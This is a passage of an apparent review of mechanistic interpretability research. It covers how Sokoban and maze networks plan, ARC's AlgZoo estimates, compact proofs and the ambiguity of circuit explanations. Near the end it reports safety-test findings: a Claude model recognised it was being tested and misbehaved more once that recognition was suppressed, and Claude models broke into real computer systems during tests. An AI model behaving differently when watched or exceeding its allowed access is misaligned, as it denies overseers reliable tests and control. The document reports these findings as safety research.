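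Most of BT4 remains unexplained. The substitutes contain about 490,000 features, and Lin and colleagues list rule checks for 21 of them. The substitutes are also imperfect. Each captures more than 60% of the variation in its layer's output, but those for the middle attention layers do noticeably worse than the rest. About 57,600 features are active in any one position, counting each square separately, so a pathway of 200 leaves out more than 99% of them. Lin and colleagues tested pathways by changing a few features at a time, which doesn't show that the features they kept could produce the move alone. They give no overall figure for how much of the network's play the pathways explain.

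## How does a Sokoban network plan?

The chess studies found signs of look-ahead but did not trace how the network works out the later moves. Researchers can read parts of a planning procedure from the weights of a much smaller network that plays Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner can never leave it, and if the corner isn't a target, the level is lost. The levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 × 8 squares. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target may block the others, so it helps to work out most of the solution before the first push.

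### An agent trained without a model of the game

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Its training is *model-free*, meaning that no part of the agent is designed to predict what a move will do. The agent tries moves and receives rewards, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded moves more likely. It also has no built-in search program.

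The DRC's hidden state is a stack of grids, called *channels*, each with one number for every square of the board. The version discussed here has three layers of 32 channels. To update a channel, the network applies *kernels*, 3 × 3 blocks of weights that calculate a square's new value from the old values at that square and its eight neighbours. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board, so information mostly travels one square per update. All three layers update three times before each move, and each round of updates is called a *tick*. The hidden state carries over to the next move, so a computation can continue across moves.

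The first evidence of planning came from the agent's behaviour. It solved 99% of new levels at the easiest difficulty, and its performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes, although it had trained with four. Guez and colleagues also made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This extra computing time raised its success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5% but did not help a simpler recurrent network without grids.

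In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC with 1.29 million parameters. The network often walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Making it stand still for the first six steps of a level removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the network followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Most of the circles therefore seem to give the network time to compute.

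### Reading the plan and changing it

A set of heuristics might also improve with more time, so behaviour alone can't settle the matter. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside another DRC. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses the result to choose its moves. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and trained linear probes for two concepts:

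- *Agent approach direction*: the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square, or "never".
- *Box push direction*: the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

The correct labels depend on what the agent does later. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square, yet it did far better than a probe that received the board itself. Adding the numbers for the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores this information at the square it concerns.

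When the probes' outputs are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, these paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often in several places at once. In one example, the network first plans an obvious but blocked route, then replaces it with a longer one. In another, it reassigns a box to a different target. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the network had 15 extra ticks, over which its plans became steadily better predictors of the agent's later moves.

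To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. They changed the agent's hidden state by adding the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. The table compares the probes' vectors with random vectors of similar size.

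| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and handmade. On standard hard levels, using their own agent and a more precise way of editing, Taufeeque and colleagues could change the direction of a box push as intended 49.3% of the time. When they tried every other direction and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate was 82.5%. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded only 7.1% and 20.7% of the time by the same two measures, so the plan for the boxes seems to matter most.

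AI agents have since rediscovered much of this. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of language-model agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but no web access. Chung was also an author of the original study. The agent team recovered an average of 8.33 of that study's 11 findings, compared with at most about two for other automated systems. It was better at finding concepts with probes than at using them to intervene, and it did not discover that plans grow from both ends.

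### How the weights build a path

Probes show that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined all 96 channels of the 2024 network and the kernels that connect them. They call 59 of the channels *path channels*. In a box-right channel, for example, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Twenty path channels concern boxes, ten concern the agent, and 29 combine several directions.

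Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover the period from 10 to 50 moves ahead. This matters when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. If the first will go right and the second down, a long-term channel stores the "down" until the first box has passed, and then the short-term channel stores it.

The network builds a path as follows:

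1. *Starting.* Kernels that read the board detect boxes and targets and activate the first few squares of a path, leading away from each box and back from each target.
2. *Extending.* *Plan-extension kernels* lengthen these pieces. In a box-right channel, one kernel copies activation a square to the right, which extends a path forwards from a box, and another copies it a square to the left, which extends a path backwards from a target. Other kernels make turns by passing activation to the channel for another direction. Their weights are smaller, so a path usually runs straight until something stops it.
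3. *Stopping.* Targets, boxes and walls contribute negative values, which cancel any activation that spills past the end of a path.
4. *Pruning.* The extension kernels carry negative values along a path just as they carry positive ones, so an obstacle at one end can erase the whole path.
5. *Choosing.* The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at each square, and the strongest one wins.

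The agent's channels copy the box's path, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box, and add a route from the agent to the box. A few other channels pick out the direction at the agent's current square, which becomes the next move. After the agent moves, the new view of the board erases that step from the plan.

A corridor with made-up weights shows how extending and pruning work. The agent is on square 1, a box is on square 2 and the target is on square 5. The box-right channel starts with 1 at square 2, because of the box, and 1 at square 4, because a push from there would reach the target. Each update adds half of each neighbouring square's value to a square's own value and keeps the result between −1 and 1. Stopping signals hold squares 1 and 5 at zero. Square 3 starts at 0 and becomes 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which joins the two pieces into a plan to push right from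 squares 2, 3 and 4.

Now put a wall on square 4 and let it hold the channel there at −2.

| Update | Square 2 (box) | Square 3 | Square 4 (wall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.25 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −1 | −2 |

The negative value spreads back from the wall until the plan to push the box right disappears. If there were also a way down from square 2, and the box-down channel had a value of 0.5 there, "right" would be stronger at first, but "down" would be stronger from the third update onward. The real network does this with many channels and nonlinear steps.

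Taufeeque and colleagues found the same sequence in a 20 × 20 level. A path growing back from the target reached a fork, continued straight, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. Negative values then spread back to the fork, and the path grew along the other branch until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers made the values near the second wall positive, the path continued straight through the wall.

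### Tests and gaps

To test pruning more widely, the researchers collected cases from 512 levels in which a planned step had suddenly weakened next to a square with a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels, but only 48.9% of the time in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values in short-term channels that have other causes, such as competition between directions. They tested this competition in a level with two equally good routes. Normally only one route remains active after a few steps, but when they set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

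They also edited channels directly on 10,000 moves to try to make the agent do something else. This worked 86.3% of the time with the box channels and 53.2% with the agent channels, which have no influence while the agent is pushing a box. The success rates with the probes from 2024 were 82.5% and 20.7%.

Another experiment tested where the network keeps its plan between moves. The researchers replaced the contents of some channels with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, which removed anything carried over from earlier. Replacing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while replacing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Replacing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to there being more path channels.

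The account also helped repair a failure. The network can't solve zigzag corridors larger than 15 × 15, and the path in its channels fades as it gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 × 25. A factor of 1.4 was less reliable, and in one 40 × 40 level the plan got stuck in a loop.

Four more networks trained from different random starts developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most had the same pattern of competition between directions. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), the published version of the study, still describes the network as only partially reverse-engineered, and the gaps are considerable:

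- Twenty-one channels have no clear role, although some seem to matter on harder levels.
- The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first. The account doesn't explain when it switches.
- Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change the plan for no apparent reason.
- The extension kernels look orderly when averaged over many channels, but most of the individual kernels that the researchers display do not match the ideal pattern.
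- The analysis mostly ignores part of the network's memory, the *cell state*. Fixing it at its average at the start of each step lowered performance by 21%.

The work describes what many parts of the network compute, often based on its weights, but doesn't use that description to derive the share of levels the network solves. It covers only one architecture and one game.

### Is this search?

A textbook search algorithm needs a way to represent states, a model of where each action leads, a rule for what to explore next, and a value for choosing among plans. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network has a counterpart to each. The extension kernels act as the model because they encode that a box pushed right moves one square right. The strength of a path acts as its value because it determines which path survives.

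These counterparts are loose, however. A textbook program would represent the whole board after each push, whereas this network treats each box separately. Unusually, the value also doesn't measure a path's length. The researchers gave the network two half-built paths for one box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, which had a stronger activation when it reached the target. When the longer path was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. In normal play, it tends to choose short paths because they reach the target first.

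In 2024, the same group tentatively concluded that the network does not search. They defined search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the best, and they used a probe to look for a value for each plan but found none. The benefit of extra time was also unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, has to explore. The later study found a value in the paths, but it is spread over the squares, and the paths compete square by square. The network therefore searches if the word covers growing, pruning and choosing among partial paths, but no one has shown that it scores complete plans against one another.

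### Networks that solve mazes

A simpler recurrent network shows a similar use of negative values. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about the experiment that led to the Sokoban work, describes a network trained to mark the route through 9 × 9 mazes and then run on a 33 × 33 one. The network appears to mark dead ends as negative and spread that mark back to each junction until only the route remains. This interpretation is based on watching the output change, without intervening on the network.

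Research on maze-solving transformers has revealed more about how they represent the maze than about how they find a path. These networks read a list of connected squares, a start and a goal, and write out the path. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies et al., 2023) used linear probes on a single token to reconstruct most of the maze from a network with 9.6 million parameters. The paper also identified an attention head that attends to squares directly connected to the current one, but did not test the head's role by intervening.

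Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, studied two networks of about 19 million parameters, which solved 94% and 97% of mazes. Attention heads in the first layer gather the two ends of each connection at the semicolon that follows it in the list. Sparse autoencoders found features for individual connections, and switching one on or off could make the network choose a path as if the maze had changed. Adding connections worked better than removing them. This causal evidence establishes that the networks use an internal map, but not how they search it, whereas Bush and colleagues could watch a path form. The path-climbing heads in the tree network come closer to a search procedure.

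Training can also determine whether a transformer keeps a map. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) compares networks that navigate grids. In one, erasing the vectors for all past directions from the eighth layer onwards did not hurt performance on longer loops, so by then the network had stored its position elsewhere. Networks trained differently still depended on those vectors, which suggests that they track their position move by move.

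## When is an explanation complete?

For AlgZoo, its collection of tiny networks, ARC treats an explanation as a *mechanistic estimate*, a figure for a network's performance that a researcher deduces from its weights instead of measuring it on examples. By that standard, the explanation of the Sokoban network is incomplete. Researchers can describe many of the steps by which the network builds a path, but they can't use the description to work out what share of levels it solves.

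Some mechanistic estimates are worthless because anyone can make them without looking at the network's weights. For example, if a network chooses among ten numbers, one can estimate its accuracy at 10%. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

### Error and surprise

ARC's simpler measure is the *mean squared error* of an estimate for a given amount of computation. The baseline is sampling, or running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. For a network with accuracy p, the mean squared error after n inputs is p(1 − p)/n. If the network is right 95.3% of the time, 1,000 inputs give a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate for the same computation. ARC conjectures that such an estimate always exists, given suitable advice about the network. Because an estimate for one network could be close by luck, ARC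 averages the error over many versions of the network, for example by adding noise to the weights.

*Surprise accounting* instead counts coincidences, measured in bits of surprise. An outcome with a probability of one half carries one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 2,048 carries 11. The total for an explanation is the surprise of everything the researcher had to check in the weights, plus any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy afterwards. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. A list of 1,000 correct two-way choices would total about 1,000 bits, because nothing in the list makes one correct answer follow from another. A short argument that covers all 1,000 cases would have a much smaller total.

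### From 10 parameters to 432

The smallest AlgZoo network discussed here reads two numbers and has to give the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller one. ARC used its analysis of the trained version to build a perfect one by hand. It has two neurons and starts with both at zero. After each number x, their new values are

h₁′ = ReLU(x − h₁ + h₂)

h₂′ = ReLU(−x + h₁ − h₂)

At the end, the logit for the first position is h₁ − h₂ and the logit for the second is h₂ − h₁.

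| Input | Neurons after the first number | Neurons after the second number | Logits | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, −2) | First position |
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) | Second position |

On (1, 3), for example, the second step gives ReLU(3 − 1 + 0) = 2 and ReLU(−3 + 1 − 0) = 0. The difference h₁ − h₂ always equals the latest number minus the previous difference, so it ends at x₁ − x₀. The first logit is larger exactly when the first number is smaller.

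The trained network has 10 parameters and only approximates this. Its errors fall in the thin slivers described earlier, where two coefficients are almost but not exactly equal. ARC's estimate of the error rate took a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise. The surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size
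- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of four wedges of the input plane
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges, to about one part in 2,048 each

ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation needed to find the weights, so it considers the network fully understood. The near-equality, which training probably had to produce, accounts for more than half of the total.

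Checking the wedges one by one works only for very small networks, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth. The next network takes three numbers as input, has 32 parameters and is 98.5% accurate. ARC shortened the analysis by using approximate symmetries in the weights. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC believes it more or less understands the network. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99% accuracy.

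The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons approximately compute. One holds the largest number before the latest one. Another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three each compare the latest number with a maximum, and two of these maxima leave out one particular earlier number. Such *leave-one-out* maxima are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest. For the list 2, 7, 5, leaving out 7 gives a maximum of 5, while leaving out 2 or 5 gives 7.

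ARC extended this idea to all ten positions and built a network with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But the hand-built network doesn't explain the trained one. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. The small approximation errors also grow as the analysis moves to more complicated neurons. ARC has no estimate for this network that competes with sampling, and has made finding one an open challenge.

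One reader who took up the post's challenge described four neurons as approximately linear functions of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and the time since the largest appeared. Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network became perfectly accurate when he set every input except the two largest to zero, and that removing almost any neuron badly hurt its accuracy. He also noticed that once the active neurons at each step are known, the rest of the computation is linear and its steps combine into a single matrix. These findings describe the network more fully, but they rely partly on patterns observed by running it. Jacob Hilton of ARC replied to one analysis that an estimate would have to deduce such correlations from the weights. In a later comment, apparently about the same networks, he called the progress "fairly marginal".

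ARC has meanwhile turned to an easier case, untrained networks with random weights. In 2026 it ran a contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to predict each neuron's average activation over random inputs. A formula gives the answer in the first layer. If a ReLU neuron's input is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Later layers are harder because their inputs are neither normal nor independent. ARC's methods beat sampling in very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows, so ARC raised the depth from 8 to 32 layers after the warm-up round. Solving this problem would still leave the question of how to handle the structure that training creates.

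### Turning an explanation into a proof

A *compact proof* must guarantee that a network's accuracy is at least some figure, using much less computation than testing every input, whereas a mechanistic estimate only has to be close. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 transformers trained from different random starts to report the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP layer, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

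The attention head attends mostly to the largest number in the list and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so in the list 5, 20, 23, 9, the 23 gets about 40 times as much attention as the 20. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but the maximum is that small in only about 0.01% of lists.

A proof can use none, some or all of the explanation. The brute-force proof uses none of it and runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. A shorter proof uses the network's division into separate paths. It shows that the network is right on a list whenever it is right on certain simpler lists, each containing at most three different numbers from the original. The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. Wherever the explanation doesn't specify a value, the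 proof assumes the most harmful one, which makes it an unusually severe kind of ablation.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Simpler lists only | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Full explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Full explanation, without a trick for combining errors | 34.9% | 2 million |

Across 102 strategies, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Gross and colleagues also counted the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation's structure were correct. The count fell from about a billion for the brute-force proof to about 16,000 for the second proof and 8,000 for the third, so proofs that used more understanding were shorter.

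The difference between the last two rows shows why it matters how the parts fit together. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is −1 or 1. The total is z, so it is never below −1. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 and −11, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −11. A better proof averages the second part over z, which gives −y, and adds this to the first part before taking the worst case. The y terms cancel, leaving only the variation in z, so the guarantee improves to −1, the true minimum.

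Gross and colleagues found that accurate explanations gave better guarantees even when the proofs were equally long. Networks whose attention scores depended more purely on a number's size tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to grade any explanation of the causal mechanism behind a network's behaviour. It treats a tight bound as a sign of accuracy and a short proof as a sign of simplicity. Wu and colleagues had already used the method to compare rival accounts of networks that combine permutations.

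Small approximation errors are the main obstacle. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. Similarly, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for 100. There may be no short explanation of why the errors in a given network mostly cancel. The researchers suggest proving less and estimating the typical case instead, which is the approach ARC takes with AlgZoo. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found a good way to bound the errors.

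### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass the same test perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looks for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

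Several algorithms compute the XOR of two bits, a and b. One checks that a OR b is true and that a AND b is false. Another checks for "a but not b" and for "b but not a", and outputs 1 if either holds. The two always give the same output but differ in their intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second.

The researchers first searched the network for circuits, meaning parts that could compute XOR perfectly on their own, and then interpreted them. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates. There can be so many partly because a neuron's activations can be read as logical values in more than one way. For example, a neuron that computes a + b takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "true", but an AND gate if only 2 does.

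They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and using interchange interventions to test where in the network each might be implemented. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches for candidate algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

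Some of this ambiguity comes from lenient tests. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers by itself, and the indirect object study in GPT-2 small had already shown that an incomplete circuit can do well on this kind of test. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so checking a circuit's answers rules out few candidates. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they also passed intervention tests.

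Later studies looked for the same problem in language models, with mixed results:

- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs for a fixed task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search returned circuits with different parts, but they were functionally interchangeable.
- *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable.
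- *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

The first two results are compatible because one study changed the inputs and the other changed the method. Both make a single published circuit look less definitive. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) recommends that researchers repeat each search on resampled data and report how much the circuit changes, as statisticians do for other estimates.

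Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Similarly, if two accounts of a network predict the same behaviour and the same effects of every intervention, choosing between them may not matter in practice. The choice matters when they differ about untested cases. For example, the clock and pizza accounts of modular addition make different predictions about which inputs a network handles worst.

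### How much freedom should the mapping have?

Interchange interventions require knowing where the network stores a variable. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train an *alignment map* to find it. The map converts an activation vector into another vector of the same length. Researchers swap some of its entries between two runs, then apply the map in reverse to get an ordinary activation vector. If the outputs change as the proposed algorithm predicts, the algorithm counts as a *causal abstraction* of the network.

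Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, under certain conditions, any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The main conditions are that every layer retains all the information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can produce it.

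The proof works because an unrestricted map can compute the algorithm itself. It can recover the complete input from the activations, then calculate any variable the algorithm uses. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the later layers give the predicted output. The intervention then succeeds even if the network never computed the variable.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. They tested a simple algorithm for indirect object identification on Pythia language models. The algorithm's only intermediate variable records whether two names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. With a flexible nonlinear map, the interventions gave the predicted result essentially every time, even in models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter model, the match was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only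 began to learn the task around step 3,000. With a linear map, the match came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and the score rose roughly in line with the model's ability.

Sutter and colleagues could find no principled reason to prefer linear maps, although the above seems to favour them. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task. As a partial remedy, they suggest testing whether a map generalises. The nonlinear map did badly when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

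Defenders of causal abstraction reply that the method was always meant to include limits on the mapping. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) links the choice of limits to what counts as a representation. It also notes that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have them. Othello-GPT once seemed to have nonlinear representations too, until researchers found that it represents "mine" and "yours" linearly.

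But a linear map can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that such a map can connect causally unrelated features so that they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible maps raise the risk. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A spurious match doesn't show that the real variable is absent, since the network may represent it differently. A successful interchange intervention is therefore good evidence only if the map is simple and works on new kinds of input.

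### Comparing explanations without stating them

Researchers can sometimes establish that two networks work in the same way without knowing what that way is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the principle that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method approximates this in three steps:

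1. For each network, make variants by changing parts that don't belong to its circuit for the task. The variants should still use the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's.
3. Check whether each network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If it always is, the score is 0. If its own variant is closer only half the time, the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure and the score is 1.

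The method was tested on six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two rely on counting. Each algorithm was compiled into a transformer, and 100 variants of it were trained. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflects how closely two algorithms are related.

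Sun and Toneva then compared language models on indirect object identification. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit and Pythia models another. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, compared with 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a much larger one. However, they must know which parts lie outside the circuit to use the method, so any uncertainty in the circuit search also affects its results. The method also assumes that linear similarity captures what matters, the same assumption disputed in the case of alignment maps.

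### Should researchers aim for complete explanations?

ARC published AlgZoo during a debate about whether the field should still try to reverse-engineer whole networks. A month earlier, in December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up this goal to focus on solving specific safety problems. Several of them had done well-known work on reverse-engineering networks. Nanda had reverse-engineered a network that learned modular addition, Bilal Chughtai had studied networks that learn group operations, and Arthur Conmy had led the work on automatic circuit discovery.

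Some researchers were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering work, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still leave large errors, other parts of a network often compensate when researchers remove one, and training readable networks costs too much for the most capable models. Important behaviour now also unfolds over long chains of reasoning and many actions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that most circuit-finding methods explain a single token, and that even a well-supported mechanism may be only one of several behind a behaviour.

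The DeepMind team recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model appeared never to misbehave but often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognised a test to do this. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better.

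The team accepts that complete reverse engineering might succeed with more time, and does not say that others should stop. But it wants to judge such work by its results on useful tasks rather than by how closely a substitute network copies the original.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who also criticised the field in 2025, are more sceptical of the goal itself. They argue that large networks are complex systems, like brains or the weather, which people can't understand by tracing individual parts. They prefer to start from large-scale patterns in a network's activations.

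ARC instead concludes from the slow progress that researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous networks and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Its approach avoids part of the sceptics' objection, since an algorithm could calculate a mechanistic estimate even if no person could follow every step. ARC says that "interpretability" may not be the right word for this approach.

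The safety argument for such estimates is that a capable system might behave well in every test and badly in some unusual situation. Sampling is a poor way to find such a rare failure, but an estimate from the weights could in principle give its probability. The DeepMind team's example addresses the same worry about misleading tests, but with a tool that already works on a current model.

Researchers who train sparse networks or split up weights share much of ARC's ambition but want parts that people can read. They also have results from small language models. Gao and colleagues used a circuit they had found in a model to predict how the model would fail, and Bushnaq and colleagues edited a model by hand. Neither group can yet calculate a model's accuracy from its parts.

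Anthropic's interpretability team, long a leading advocate of full understanding, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at different levels of abstraction. One reason for the change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may need to inspect activations to notice misbehaviour. Another is that Claude models have broken into real computer systems during tests, and the company needs to find out why. These are reasons to use partial explanations now, whether or not complete ones are possible.
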